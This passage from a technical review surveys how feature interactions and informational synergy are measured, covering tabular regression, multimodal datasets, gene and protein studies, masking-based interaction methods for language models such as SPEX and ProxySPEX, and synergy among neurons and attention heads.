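Adding pair terms to the additive model halves the error on bike rentals, which removes three quarters of the variance the additive model leaves unexplained. This is probably because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends. Pair terms make almost no difference on the income and diabetes datasets. XGBoost ran with its default settings, so its lower scores on some datasets may be due to poor tuning.

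*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) covered more datasets and measured higher-order terms separately. Its model, MJBoost, can represent interactions of any order, and an exact calculation splits the model's predictions into main effects, pair effects and a higher-order remainder. A feature's main effect is the average prediction at each of its values, minus the overall average, when the other features vary independently. On most synthetic targets with known interactions, the calculated shares were within 0.04 of the true ones.

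Across 35 benchmark regression tasks, main effects accounted for a median of 95% of the variance of the predictions, pairwise interactions 5.7% and higher-order terms 0.8%. Removing the higher-order terms raised the prediction error by a median of 4.1%. In a typical case, predicting house prices in King County, around Seattle, the error was $125,100 with main effects alone, $104,100 with pairwise interactions added and $100,200 with higher-order terms as well.

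A few tasks depended far more on higher-order terms. Removing those terms multiplied the error by about 21 for predicting the frame rates of computer games, by 13 for video transcoding, by 5 for auction verification and by 3.5 for a naval propulsion plant.

A small share of variance can therefore correspond to a large effect on accuracy. The frame rates have a standard deviation of 54.6, and the full model's error is 0.22. Without higher-order terms the error is about 4.5, which still leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained. If errors are roughly Gaussian, each halving of the error adds one bit of information, so the full model captures about 8 bits about the frame rate, and more than half of them depend on the higher-order terms.

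Such comparisons can also underrate interactions if the additive model includes the wrong pairs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) fitted a large pretrained model to each table, extracted the interactions it used and added them to additive models. This consistently improved predictions, which suggests that the usual selection rules miss useful interactions.

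### What a small gap implies

When a flexible model predicts only slightly better than an additive one, it has found few interactions that improve its predictions with the data available. The features may still have substantial synergy.

On Krishnamoorthy's parity task, the gap was close to zero because no model found the combinations that determine the label. Synergy can also exist without a functional interaction, as it does in a sum of independent features. Classification hides more synergy, because a classifier only has to rank examples or put them on the right side of a threshold. For example, the additive score x₁ + x₂ ranks the inputs of an AND gate perfectly, with an AUC of 1, although the gate has at least 0.19 bits of synergy.

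Interactions also depend on the scale of the target. If two treatments each halve the number of bacteria, their effects multiply on the original scale but add on a logarithmic scale. Converting the target to logarithms removes the interaction but doesn't change any mutual information, so the synergy stays the same. Additive classifiers usually add log-odds, and gene studies usually add logarithms of expression, so both treat effects that multiply the odds or the expression level as additive.

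A large gap is better evidence, since it shows that some interaction helps prediction. But it does not measure the amount of synergy, because correlation between the features can add to the synergy or offset it.

### Information from images, text and sound

*Multimodal* datasets combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as images and text. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, treated each modality as one feature and estimated all four parts of the decomposition, using the BROJA definition. BROJA requires a search over joint distributions, which they carried out in two ways:

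- CVX groups the values of each modality into clusters and solves the search exactly. It can handle about 100 values per variable.
- BATCH works with continuous data. A neural network represents the joint distribution, and an adjustment step keeps it consistent with classifiers that each see only one modality.

The table gives their estimates in bits. The last column shows the range of synergy that other non-negative measures could give for the same mutual information values.

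| Dataset and target | Redundant | Unique (total) | Synergistic | Synergy as share of total | Possible synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, questions about generated scenes | 0.55 | 0.48 | 5.16 | 83% | 4.61–5.16 |
| VQA 2.0, questions about photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 | 75% | 4.13–4.92 |
| MUSTARD, sarcasm | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.16–0.31 |
| UR-FUNNY, humour | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 50% | 0.05–0.09 |
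| ENRICO, app screen designs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 17% | 0–0.72 |
| AV-MNIST, digits seen and heard | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 7% | 0–0.11 |
| MOSEI, sentiment | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 5% | 0–0.07 |
| MIMIC, medical records | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 4% | 0–0.01 |

The two question-answering datasets have by far the most synergy, as their designers intended. VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different images that require different answers. Among the other six datasets, synergy is the largest component only in those for sarcasm and humour, where a speaker's words and manner may conflict. ENRICO has the largest share of redundancy, at 37%, although VQA 2.0 has slightly more redundancy in bits. For the last four datasets, the synergy could be zero under another measure.

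The estimated shares are more believable than the amounts in bits. CLEVR questions have only 28 possible answers, so the features can carry at most 4.8 bits of information about the answer, but the estimated parts add up to 6.19 bits.

Liang and colleagues also tested the estimators on generated data. Both recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR, but they were less accurate on 50-dimensional signals. On a dataset designed to contain 0.56 bits of synergy and nothing else, CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy and BATCH 0.15, and both estimated some redundancy. BATCH recovered about half of the intended information on the datasets designed to be purely redundant or purely unique, compared with about a quarter on the synergy dataset.

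The intended values came from how the labels were generated, not from a BROJA calculation, so part of the mismatch may come from differing definitions. An additive model reached 66% accuracy on the supposedly pure synergy dataset, and the best of ten models reached 74%, so the label clearly did not depend on the features in the way it does in XOR.

As a further check, three people rated 50 examples from each of six datasets for redundancy, uniqueness and synergy on a scale from 0 to 5. In four datasets, the category they rated highest was also the largest in the estimates. In the other two, sarcasm and humour, they gave the highest rating to information in the language alone. The raters also disagreed about these two datasets, and their agreement on synergy was slightly below chance. The ratings therefore support the estimates where the answer is fairly obvious, but they can't settle the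 two cases in which synergy arose without deliberate balancing.

Liang and colleagues found high synergy in two smaller applications. In pancreatic cancer, tissue images and genetic data had 0.15 bits of synergy about the outcome, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 bits of unique information. Typed text and typing rhythm from teenagers' phones had 0.40 bits of synergy about their moods and only 0.04 bits of unique information. The cancer data came from 209 patients and the phone data from 17 people, so both estimates need replication.

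### The best additive approximation of a multimodal model

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a test that removes the interactions from a trained model without training another one. For a model f that scores a text t and an image v, the method, called EMAP, has three steps:

1. Run the model on every combination of text and image in the test set, including mismatched ones.
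2. For each text, average the scores over all images. For each image, average the scores over all texts.
3. Replace the score of each real pair by its text average plus its image average, minus the overall average.

Hessel and Lee prove that the new scores are the closest possible sum of a text score and an image score, in squared error over all combinations. Any loss of accuracy measures how much the predictions relied on interactions between text and image. The new scores can still include interactions among words and among parts of an image.

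On VQA 2.0, the accuracy of a pretrained network called LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. On GQA, another dataset balanced to require both inputs, it fell from 60.3% to 41.0%. Both reduced accuracies are still well above the 23.4% and 18.1% that always giving the most common answer would score, so text and image also supply useful information separately. Liang and colleagues likewise estimated that about a quarter of the information in VQA 2.0 is not synergistic.

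Hessel and Lee then applied EMAP to seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the intent of Instagram posts, the sentiment of tweets and the popularity of Reddit posts. The score changed by at most 0.4 points on six tasks and fell by 2.4 points on the seventh, which concerns how a tweet's image and text relate.

On one sentiment task with text and images, the best interactive model scored 80.9% and a linear model 76.1%. The interactive model's additive approximation, which removes interactions between text and image, still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from better use of each modality separately. Comparing two separately trained models can therefore overstate the benefit of combining modalities.

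Hessel and Lee warn that these results describe particular models rather than the tasks. Additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of one text bit and one image bit, all except XOR and its opposite. But when Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical circuits with three bits from each modality, they found none that an additive model could fit perfectly. The real tasks may not need non-additive functions, or the models may have had too little data to learn them. Six of the seven tasks had 4,000 examples or fewer.

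### Pairs of genes

Biologists can test directly whether two genes' effects add by switching on each gene separately and then both together. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used such an experiment with 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained seven deep-learning models on the single genes and half the pairs, then used them to predict the activity of 1,000 other genes for the remaining pairs.

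Every model had a larger error than an additive baseline that summed the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale and used no data on pairs. The data still contained interactions. Of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, 5,035 (about 4%) departed from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. The joint effect was weaker than the sum in 2.3% of all combinations and stronger in 0.6%. Biologists call only the stronger effects synergistic, a narrower and different meaning from the one in information theory.

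The 4% figure understates how common interactions are among genes that respond, because it includes measured genes that neither switched-on gene affects. For those genes, the additive prediction of no change is correct but uninformative. The baseline's success also reflects the deep models' weakness as much as the biology, since the models rarely predicted the stronger-than-additive effects and were rarely right when they did.

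Later evidence is more mixed. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established deep models across ten datasets. But in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, a nonlinear model beat an additive rule, most clearly on pairs whose joint effect was unlike either single effect. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that deep models do better on some newer measures of accuracy and describes the question as open.

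### Mutations in proteins

In proteins, an interaction between mutations is called *epistasis*. In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue that most studies overestimate it. Many studies measure the effects of mutations relative to one reference sequence, so measurement errors accumulate in the interaction terms. An interaction between k mutations combines 2ᵏ measurements, so if their errors are independent, a four-way term has four times the standard error of a single measurement. Park and colleagues instead average effects over all sequences and allow for an overall nonlinearity, such as a limit on what the instrument can record.

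Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that this method is mathematically equivalent to the least-squares fits in many of the original studies. They conclude that the two sides fit the same functions to the 20 proteins in dispute and differ only in how they interpret the terms.

A protein might work only if it has both of two mutations. Relative to the sequence with neither mutation, each mutation alone does nothing, so the whole effect is an interaction. On average over all four sequences, however, each mutation raises the chance that the protein works, and main effects explain two thirds of the variance. Both descriptions give the same prediction for every sequence. Anyone who claims that main effects explain most of a protein's function therefore needs to state what the effects are relative to.

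### Whether main effects dominate

Consistent results from quite different data support the view that main effects dominate. Main effects carry most of the variance in the median regression task, additive approximations preserve the accuracy of multimodal models on most unbalanced tasks, and adding single-gene effects predicted the effects of gene pairs better than deep learning did. A fault in one method would be unlikely to explain all of these results.

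But several of these results depend on averaging, which favours main effects. If a target is 1 only when three independent fair bits are all 1, main effects explain 43% of its variance, pairs another 43%, and the three-way term only 14%. A small higher-order share can therefore come from a rule that requires every feature.

The choice of features also removes synergy before anyone measures it. People tend to record quantities that are informative by themselves, and they often combine measurements in advance. For example, body-mass index in a health survey already combines height and weight. Multimodal studies treat a whole image as one feature, so any synergy among its pixels counts as information from the image alone. We can therefore infer little about synergy among pixels, words or neurons from results on tables and pairs of modalities.

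Noise may also hide interactions. On the four tasks where Cheon and colleagues found the greatest dependence on higher-order terms, the full model's error was less than 6% of the target's standard deviation. Four tasks is a small sample, but the pattern fits the calculations for random systems, in which synergy increased as the features determined the target more completely.

Accurate prediction also limits how much synergy can remain undiscovered, because a model that predicts a target almost perfectly leaves little for an unknown combination of features to explain. When models predict poorly, we can't tell whether they have missed any synergy. This is the case for a forest-fire dataset in the same benchmark, where MJBoost, EBM and LightGBM all did slightly worse than predicting the average.

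For tables whose columns people chose, the evidence suggests that interactions matter modestly in most datasets and are decisive in a minority. The evidence is weaker for synergy measured in bits, because most studies of tables report variance or accuracy, and the direct estimates come from few datasets and depend on clustering or binning.

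## Masking experiments on trained models

Masking experiments test how individual words or image patches affect a trained model's output. Many comparisons of additive and interactive models treat a whole text or image as one feature, so they reveal little about combinations of words or pixels. In a masking experiment, the experimenter hides a random subset of one input's words or patches, records the model's output, and repeats this thousands of times with different subsets. Only the set of visible parts changes, so a function fitted to the records shows whether the parts contribute separately or in combination.

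In text, a placeholder replaces each hidden word. The output must be a single number, which for a classifier is usually the score for one class. For a model that writes answers, the number measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked input.

### The Fourier expansion

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the three-word review "Never dull, superb". The table gives an invented score for each set of visible words, and higher scores are more positive.

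| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −2 |
| dull | −2 |
| superb | 2 |
| never, dull | 2 |
| never, superb | 0 |
| dull, superb | 0 |
| all three | 4 |

The *Fourier expansion* writes the score f(S) of any visible set S as a sum of parities:

f(S) = Σ F(T) (−1)^|S∩T|,

where the sum runs over all sets of words T. The sign is positive if an even number of the words in T are visible and negative if an odd number are. Each coefficient F(T) is the average of f(S) (−1)^|S∩T| over all 2ⁿ masks of n words. In the example, five coefficients are nonzero:

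- F(∅) = 0.5, the average score
- F({never}) = F({dull}) = −0.5
- F({superb}) = −1
- F({never, dull}) = 1.5

On average, showing a word changes the score by −2F, so showing "dull" raises it by 1, although showing "dull" alone lowers it by 2. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *SPEX*. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but these scores don't show that the two words form a double negative.

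The squared coefficients, excluding F(∅), sum to the variance of the score over all masks. Single words account for 1.5 of the 3.75 here, so the best main-effects model explains 40% of the variance. Researchers call this share, R², the *faithfulness* of a fitted function.

The Möbius terms described earlier contain the same information as the Fourier coefficients, but they measure every effect relative to the fully masked input. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because small errors in the outputs remain small in the coefficients, whereas Möbius terms can amplify them. Simple formulas convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius terms, Shapley values and Shapley-type interaction indices.

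### SPEX

A review of 300 words has 2³⁰⁰ coefficients, too many to calculate. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that few coefficients are large and that each large one involves few words. It finds the large ones in four steps.

1. Set up eight on–off switches, each connected to a random half of the words. Flipping a switch hides its visible words and reveals its hidden ones. The 256 possible settings give 256 masks.
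2. Calculate 256 sums of coefficients from the outputs. Each sum combines coefficients that these masks cannot tell apart. If the masks always showed "never" and "dull" together or hid them together, for example, the pair's coefficient would merge with the average, giving 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the 256 masks with a fixed set of words flipped. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes an odd number of the flipped words. Flipping "dull" changes the sum in the example to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Over several such repetitions, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words behind a large coefficient. SPEX takes the flipped sets from an error-correcting code, so it can identify the words even if some signs are wrong.
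4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it. This can leave another sum with only one large coefficient, so the search continues until it finds no more.

SPEX uses three independent sets of switches. It needs 31,488 queries to the model for inputs of about 100 to 200 words and 43,008 for inputs of 1,000 to 2,000. By comparison, a 1,000-word input contains more than eight trillion groups of five words.

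Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the sentiment task, the small language model DistilBERT classified film reviews. In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, and from DROP, which require operations such as counting or addition. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks. The table gives the average R² on new random masks. Its middle column shows the better of two main-effects fits, LIME and Banzhaf values.

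| Task and input length | Main effects | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Single words explain about 60% of the variance in long reviews, and single words or sentences explain 29% to 53% in the question-answering tasks. These shares are well below the 95% median for main effects in the regression tables of Cheon and colleagues, partly because Kang and colleagues chose tasks that require combinations. SPEX leaves a quarter or more of the variance unexplained on most long inputs. The rest may come from many weak interactions or from interactions among many words, so the SPEX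 column gives only a lower limit on what interactions contribute.

An interaction can point to the cause of an error. In a case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever".

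*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that used ordinary text instead of masks. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the error rate close to zero. This supports the SPEX result, although the two tests don't show whether changing only "pulling" and "lever" would have been enough.

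### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by using a cheap substitute, or proxy, for the model:

1. Query the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict its output from the mask.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly. Where a tree splits on a word, averaging the coefficients of the two branches gives the coefficients for sets without that word. Half the difference gives those for sets with it.
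4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves predictions in cross-validation, refit their values to the recorded outputs.

Trees suit this purpose because they split on one word at a time, so they can learn staircase functions step by step.

The tests covered the same three tasks plus MS-COCO, in which the model CLIP matches images to captions and the features are image patches and words. For HotpotQA and DROP, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists one with 3 billion. Each task had 20 to 50 examples, and inputs had 60 to 512 features. The number of masks ranged from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of features, or about 5,000 to 20,000 masks for a 300-word review.

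ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than the LASSO, a main-effects fit that sets weak effects to zero. It matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Because training the trees takes time, the overall speed-up was smaller, about threefold for sentiment and fivefold for MS-COCO. Hiding the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than hiding those the LASSO selected.

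About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit on the sentiment and MS-COCO tasks. Each review had at least 256 words, so this is less than one coefficient per word. A few interactions therefore account for much of what the main-effects fit misses, and many individual words have almost no effect.

### The hierarchy of interactions

ProxySPEX works best when important interactions contain smaller important ones. Butler and colleagues tested whether they do on 20 samples from the sentiment and MS-COCO tasks, using SPEX, which does not assume such a hierarchy. They ran SPEX until its fit explained more than 90% of the variance and then took the k largest coefficients. For each coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the k largest. On average, this was true for more than 80% of the smaller sets.

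This average includes single features, which pass the test whenever the average score F(∅) is among the largest coefficients, so the figure for true interactions could be lower than 80%. A second, more informative measure is the share of the k largest coefficients whose feature set can be built up from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, with the coefficient of every intermediate set also among the k largest. This share was nearly 100%.

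Pure parities would fail both tests because they have no smaller terms, so they appear to be rare in these two tasks. This supports the earlier suggestion that real targets resemble staircases more than parities.

A hierarchy can exist even when no word is informative in isolation. Suppose the output is 1 only if three particular words are all visible. Every subset of the three then has a coefficient of the same size, ⅛, so the hierarchy is perfect, but showing only one or two of the words leaves the output at 0. The result therefore excludes frequent parities but still allows frequent rules that require several words at once.

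A search that relies on hierarchy can also miss large interactions that occur without smaller ones among the same features. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random five-way parities with no smaller terms, and boosted trees fitted it poorly. Testing the fit on new masks helps detect this problem, since any interaction the trees miss adds to the unexplained variance, but a low R² does not show which interactions are missing.

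### Training examples and attention heads

The same method applies to anything an experimenter can remove. In one case study, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the output was how strongly a trained classifier favoured the correct label for one test image. Each query requires training a new classifier on a subset of the images. Butler and colleagues used 300,000 classifiers from an earlier study, each trained on a random half of the images, and analysed 60 test images.

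ProxySPEX found redundant groups of images, which were often near-duplicates, and synergistic groups, whose joint effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects. For one test image of a car, the synergistic group was a low sports car, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe. Butler and colleagues suggest that such images together define a boundary between classes that no single image defines. The evidence for this interpretation is mostly visual. They acknowledge that their rule for identifying synergy is imperfect, since it selected some redundant bird images for a picture of a frog.

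In the second case study, Butler and colleagues removed *attention heads*, the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and studied three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the network. For each group of 96 heads, they switched off random subsets 5,000 times and recorded accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the fitted functions to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions.

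At every size tested, the subset ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy than the one the LASSO chose or the best of 5,000 random subsets. The reduced model sometimes did better than the full one. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers than in early ones, and most were between heads in the same layer. The study used one model and one school subject. With 111 questions, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences could be due to chance.

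### Faster estimation

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce ProxySHAP, which improves on ProxySPEX in two ways. First, it calculates interaction indices directly from the leaves of the trees, which avoids the Fourier step and the computation that can grow exponentially with tree depth. Second, it can correct errors in the proxy. The model's interactions are the proxy's interactions plus those of the *residual*, the difference between the model's outputs and the proxy's predictions. ProxySHAP estimates the residual's interactions from the same masks.

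In tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX with few queries and lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, with many queries. Some of the tests could favour tree-based proxies because the models being explained were boosted trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

The residual correction could in principle recover interactions that the trees miss, but it can also make the estimates worse. Its variance grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks, where n is the number of features and k is the order of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For three-way interactions among 300 words, the second condition requires far more than 90,000 masks, so non-hierarchical interactions in long texts remain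 hard to find.

### How interactions change during fine-tuning

Masking the same prompt at different stages of training shows which interactions a model gains and loses. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a pretrained model trains further on example prompts and answers. They used AND and OR interactions instead of Fourier coefficients. An AND interaction takes effect when all the words in a set are visible, and an OR interaction takes effect when at least one is.

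Fine-tuning had two stages. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions and gained few. Most of the lost interactions involved many words, and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. Later, the models gained many interactions of the same kind, while the gap between training and test loss widened. The interactions that lasted throughout involved few words and mostly favoured the correct answer. In most cases, more than half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared with the same sign in a different model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning at first mainly removes noise and later starts to overfit, so tracking interactions could help people decide when to stop.

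Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, found a similar division without fine-tuning. Interactions shared by two language models tended to involve few words and push the prediction in the same direction, while those found in only one model largely cancelled each other out.

The cancelling interactions may partly result from how they are measured. As with protein mutations, errors build up in high-order terms. An AND interaction among ten words combines 1,024 outputs, so small irregularities in those outputs can produce large terms that cancel each other and differ between models. Low-order interactions are less affected because they combine fewer outputs.

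Trivial changes to a prompt can alter its interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the strong interactions before and after small changes to the format of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

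When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% remained stable, meaning that they kept their sign and changed in size by less than a factor of two. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Across 50 open models, instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models, mainly because their low-order interactions were more stable. A list of interactions therefore describes how a model handles one exact wording, and an analyst should check whether the list still holds when the format changes.

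### Limits of masking

Masked inputs are unnatural. A uniformly random mask hides about half the words, and only one mask in 32 leaves a given five-word phrase intact. The measured interactions may therefore partly reflect how a model responds to masked text rather than how it processes the original. Faithfulness doesn't address this problem, because it measures how well a function predicts the model's outputs for other masked texts. Replacing words with synonyms, as in the trolley example, is a better check.

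The results also describe functional interactions between words, not information in bits. The experimenter hides each word independently, but words in real text depend on each other. A large Fourier coefficient for a pair of words therefore doesn't show that the pair carries synergistic information about the output in ordinary language.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise practical objections in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Yu is also an author of SPEX and ProxySPEX. The two argue that interactions between words are hard for people to interpret, that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets, and that nobody has shown that its results lead to better model reasoning. They also question the comparison with human annotations in HotpotQA, because the annotators marked individual supporting facts rather than interactions between them.

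Apart from GPT-4o mini in the trolley example, the language models in the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Larger models may combine more words at once or depend less on particular wordings, and these experiments cannot show which.

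## Synergy measured between the parts of a network

Researchers have also measured synergy inside networks, where the features are neurons, attention heads or larger modules. They have to choose which parts to measure, what number represents each part's activity, and what target to use. Different choices can give different results for the same network.

### Neurons in small image classifiers

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) trained 20 small networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. Within each layer, they calculated the O-information of groups of neurons together with the digit label, and looked for the most negative value (synergy) and the most positive (redundancy). They built groups of more than six neurons by adding one neuron at a time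 to the best smaller group.

Redundancy dominated the first layer, and synergy the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early neurons detect edges shared by many digits, while late neurons specialise in the final decision.

They then tested whether the synergistic neurons matter. Because removing neurons from a trained network can lower accuracy just by giving the remaining neurons unfamiliar inputs, they instead reset the most synergistic group in each layer to its initial weights and retrained it with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they did the same with random neurons or with those that individually carried the most information about the label. Choosing neurons by their individual information did about as well as choosing them at random.

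This shows that the score picks useful groups, but its advantage may come from avoiding duplicates rather than from finding synergy. Ranking neurons individually can select several that carry the same information, whereas a group with very negative O-information is unlikely to consist mostly of duplicates. The calculation also used a Gaussian method, which can miss XOR-type synergy. Clauw and colleagues name the small networks and simple dataset as a main limitation.

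### The synergistic core

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues studied the same question in language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They examined models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families in four steps.

1. They gave each model prompts for six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. The model generated a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to each prompt.
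2. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. Each head's activity during a response is therefore a series of 100 numbers.
3. For every pair of heads, they treated the two current values as the features and the two values at the next token as the target. *Integrated information decomposition* splits the information between present and future into 16 terms, one for each combination of a type of information now and a type at the next token. They kept two terms: synergy that remains synergy, and redundancy that remains redundancy.
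4. They averaged each head's two scores over all its pairs, ranked the heads on each score, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

In a simple case of persistent synergy, two heads each hold a random bit, and the XOR of the bits stays the same from one token to the next while the bits change unpredictably. Neither bit alone predicts anything, but the pair predicts the next XOR. In a simple case of persistent redundancy, both heads could hold the same bit and keep it.

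In every model, heads in the middle layers ranked highest, and heads in the early and late layers ranked lowest. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a *synergistic core* and the rest a redundant periphery. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they found the same pattern when they measured *experts* instead of heads. Experts are modules in a network that sends each token through only a few of them.

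The pattern develops during training, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce it. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from different stages of training, the ranks looked random at first, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the pattern to the human brain, where earlier work using the same method found more synergy in regions linked to complex thought and more redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

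However, both rankings use the same set of positions, so the differences between them always average zero across a model, regardless of how much synergy it contains. A high rank means that a head is more synergistic, relative to its redundancy, than other heads in the same model, but the head may still have less synergy than redundancy in bits.

### Ablation and fine-tuning

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether highly ranked heads matter by switching heads off one after another, starting with the highest-ranked. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model on the same text. In all four models, this order changed the probabilities more than a random order did.

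They also added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Disturbing the top 25% of heads reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random heads, and disturbing the most redundant heads reduced it least.

A third experiment trained only the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per condition. The effect sizes are *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, corrected for small samples.

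| Training method | Synergistic vs random half | Synergistic vs redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on MATH problems | g ≈ 1.4 | g ≈ 5.0 |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | no significant difference | no significant difference |

With five runs per condition, the approximate 95% interval for the advantage over a random half is 0 to 2.8, so this advantage could be small. The advantage over the redundant half is clear, with an interval of 2.5 to 7.5. A large g also doesn't imply a large gain in accuracy, because it can result from runs that differ very little from each other.

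Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning promotes generalization, which needs synergy, whereas supervised training promotes memorization, which any part of the network can support. But the two methods also used different training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

### What the synergy score measures

The calculation covers only pairs of heads, so it would miss a three-way parity. Riedl and Rosas cite the synergistic core as a leading example of synergy in AI, but they say that such pairwise ranks miss higher-order synergy and need to be compared with a null model.

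Reducing each head to one number per token also discards most of what it contributes. Suppose a head writes a vector in one direction for singular nouns and an equally long vector in the opposite direction for plural ones. Its output distinguishes singular from plural, but its recorded activity is the same for both. The measure therefore captures synergy in how strongly heads write, not in what they write. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a simplification.

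The definition of redundancy causes a less obvious problem. The paper's methods section gives Williams and Beer's formula, while Riedl and Rosas say the calculation uses minimum mutual information (MMI). Rosas is an author of both papers. Two independent bits count as synergistic under both definitions.

Across time steps, this can make unrelated heads look synergistic. Suppose two independent heads each hold a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and repeat it at the next token. The pair's present gives 2 bits of information about its future, intuitively one from each head. Under MMI, however, the 16 terms include 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative terms elsewhere that bring the total back to 2. In general, two independent heads get persistent synergy equal to twice the information that the less predictable head gives about its own next value.

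A high rank could therefore mark heads whose activity is steady from token to token and unrelated to that of other heads. One could check this by pairing a head's activity in one response with another head's activity in a different response. Any synergy that remained could not come from the two heads interacting.

### Whether layer position explains the results

Highly ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random comparison heads come from the whole model. The ablation results could therefore reflect the importance of middle layers rather than of synergy.

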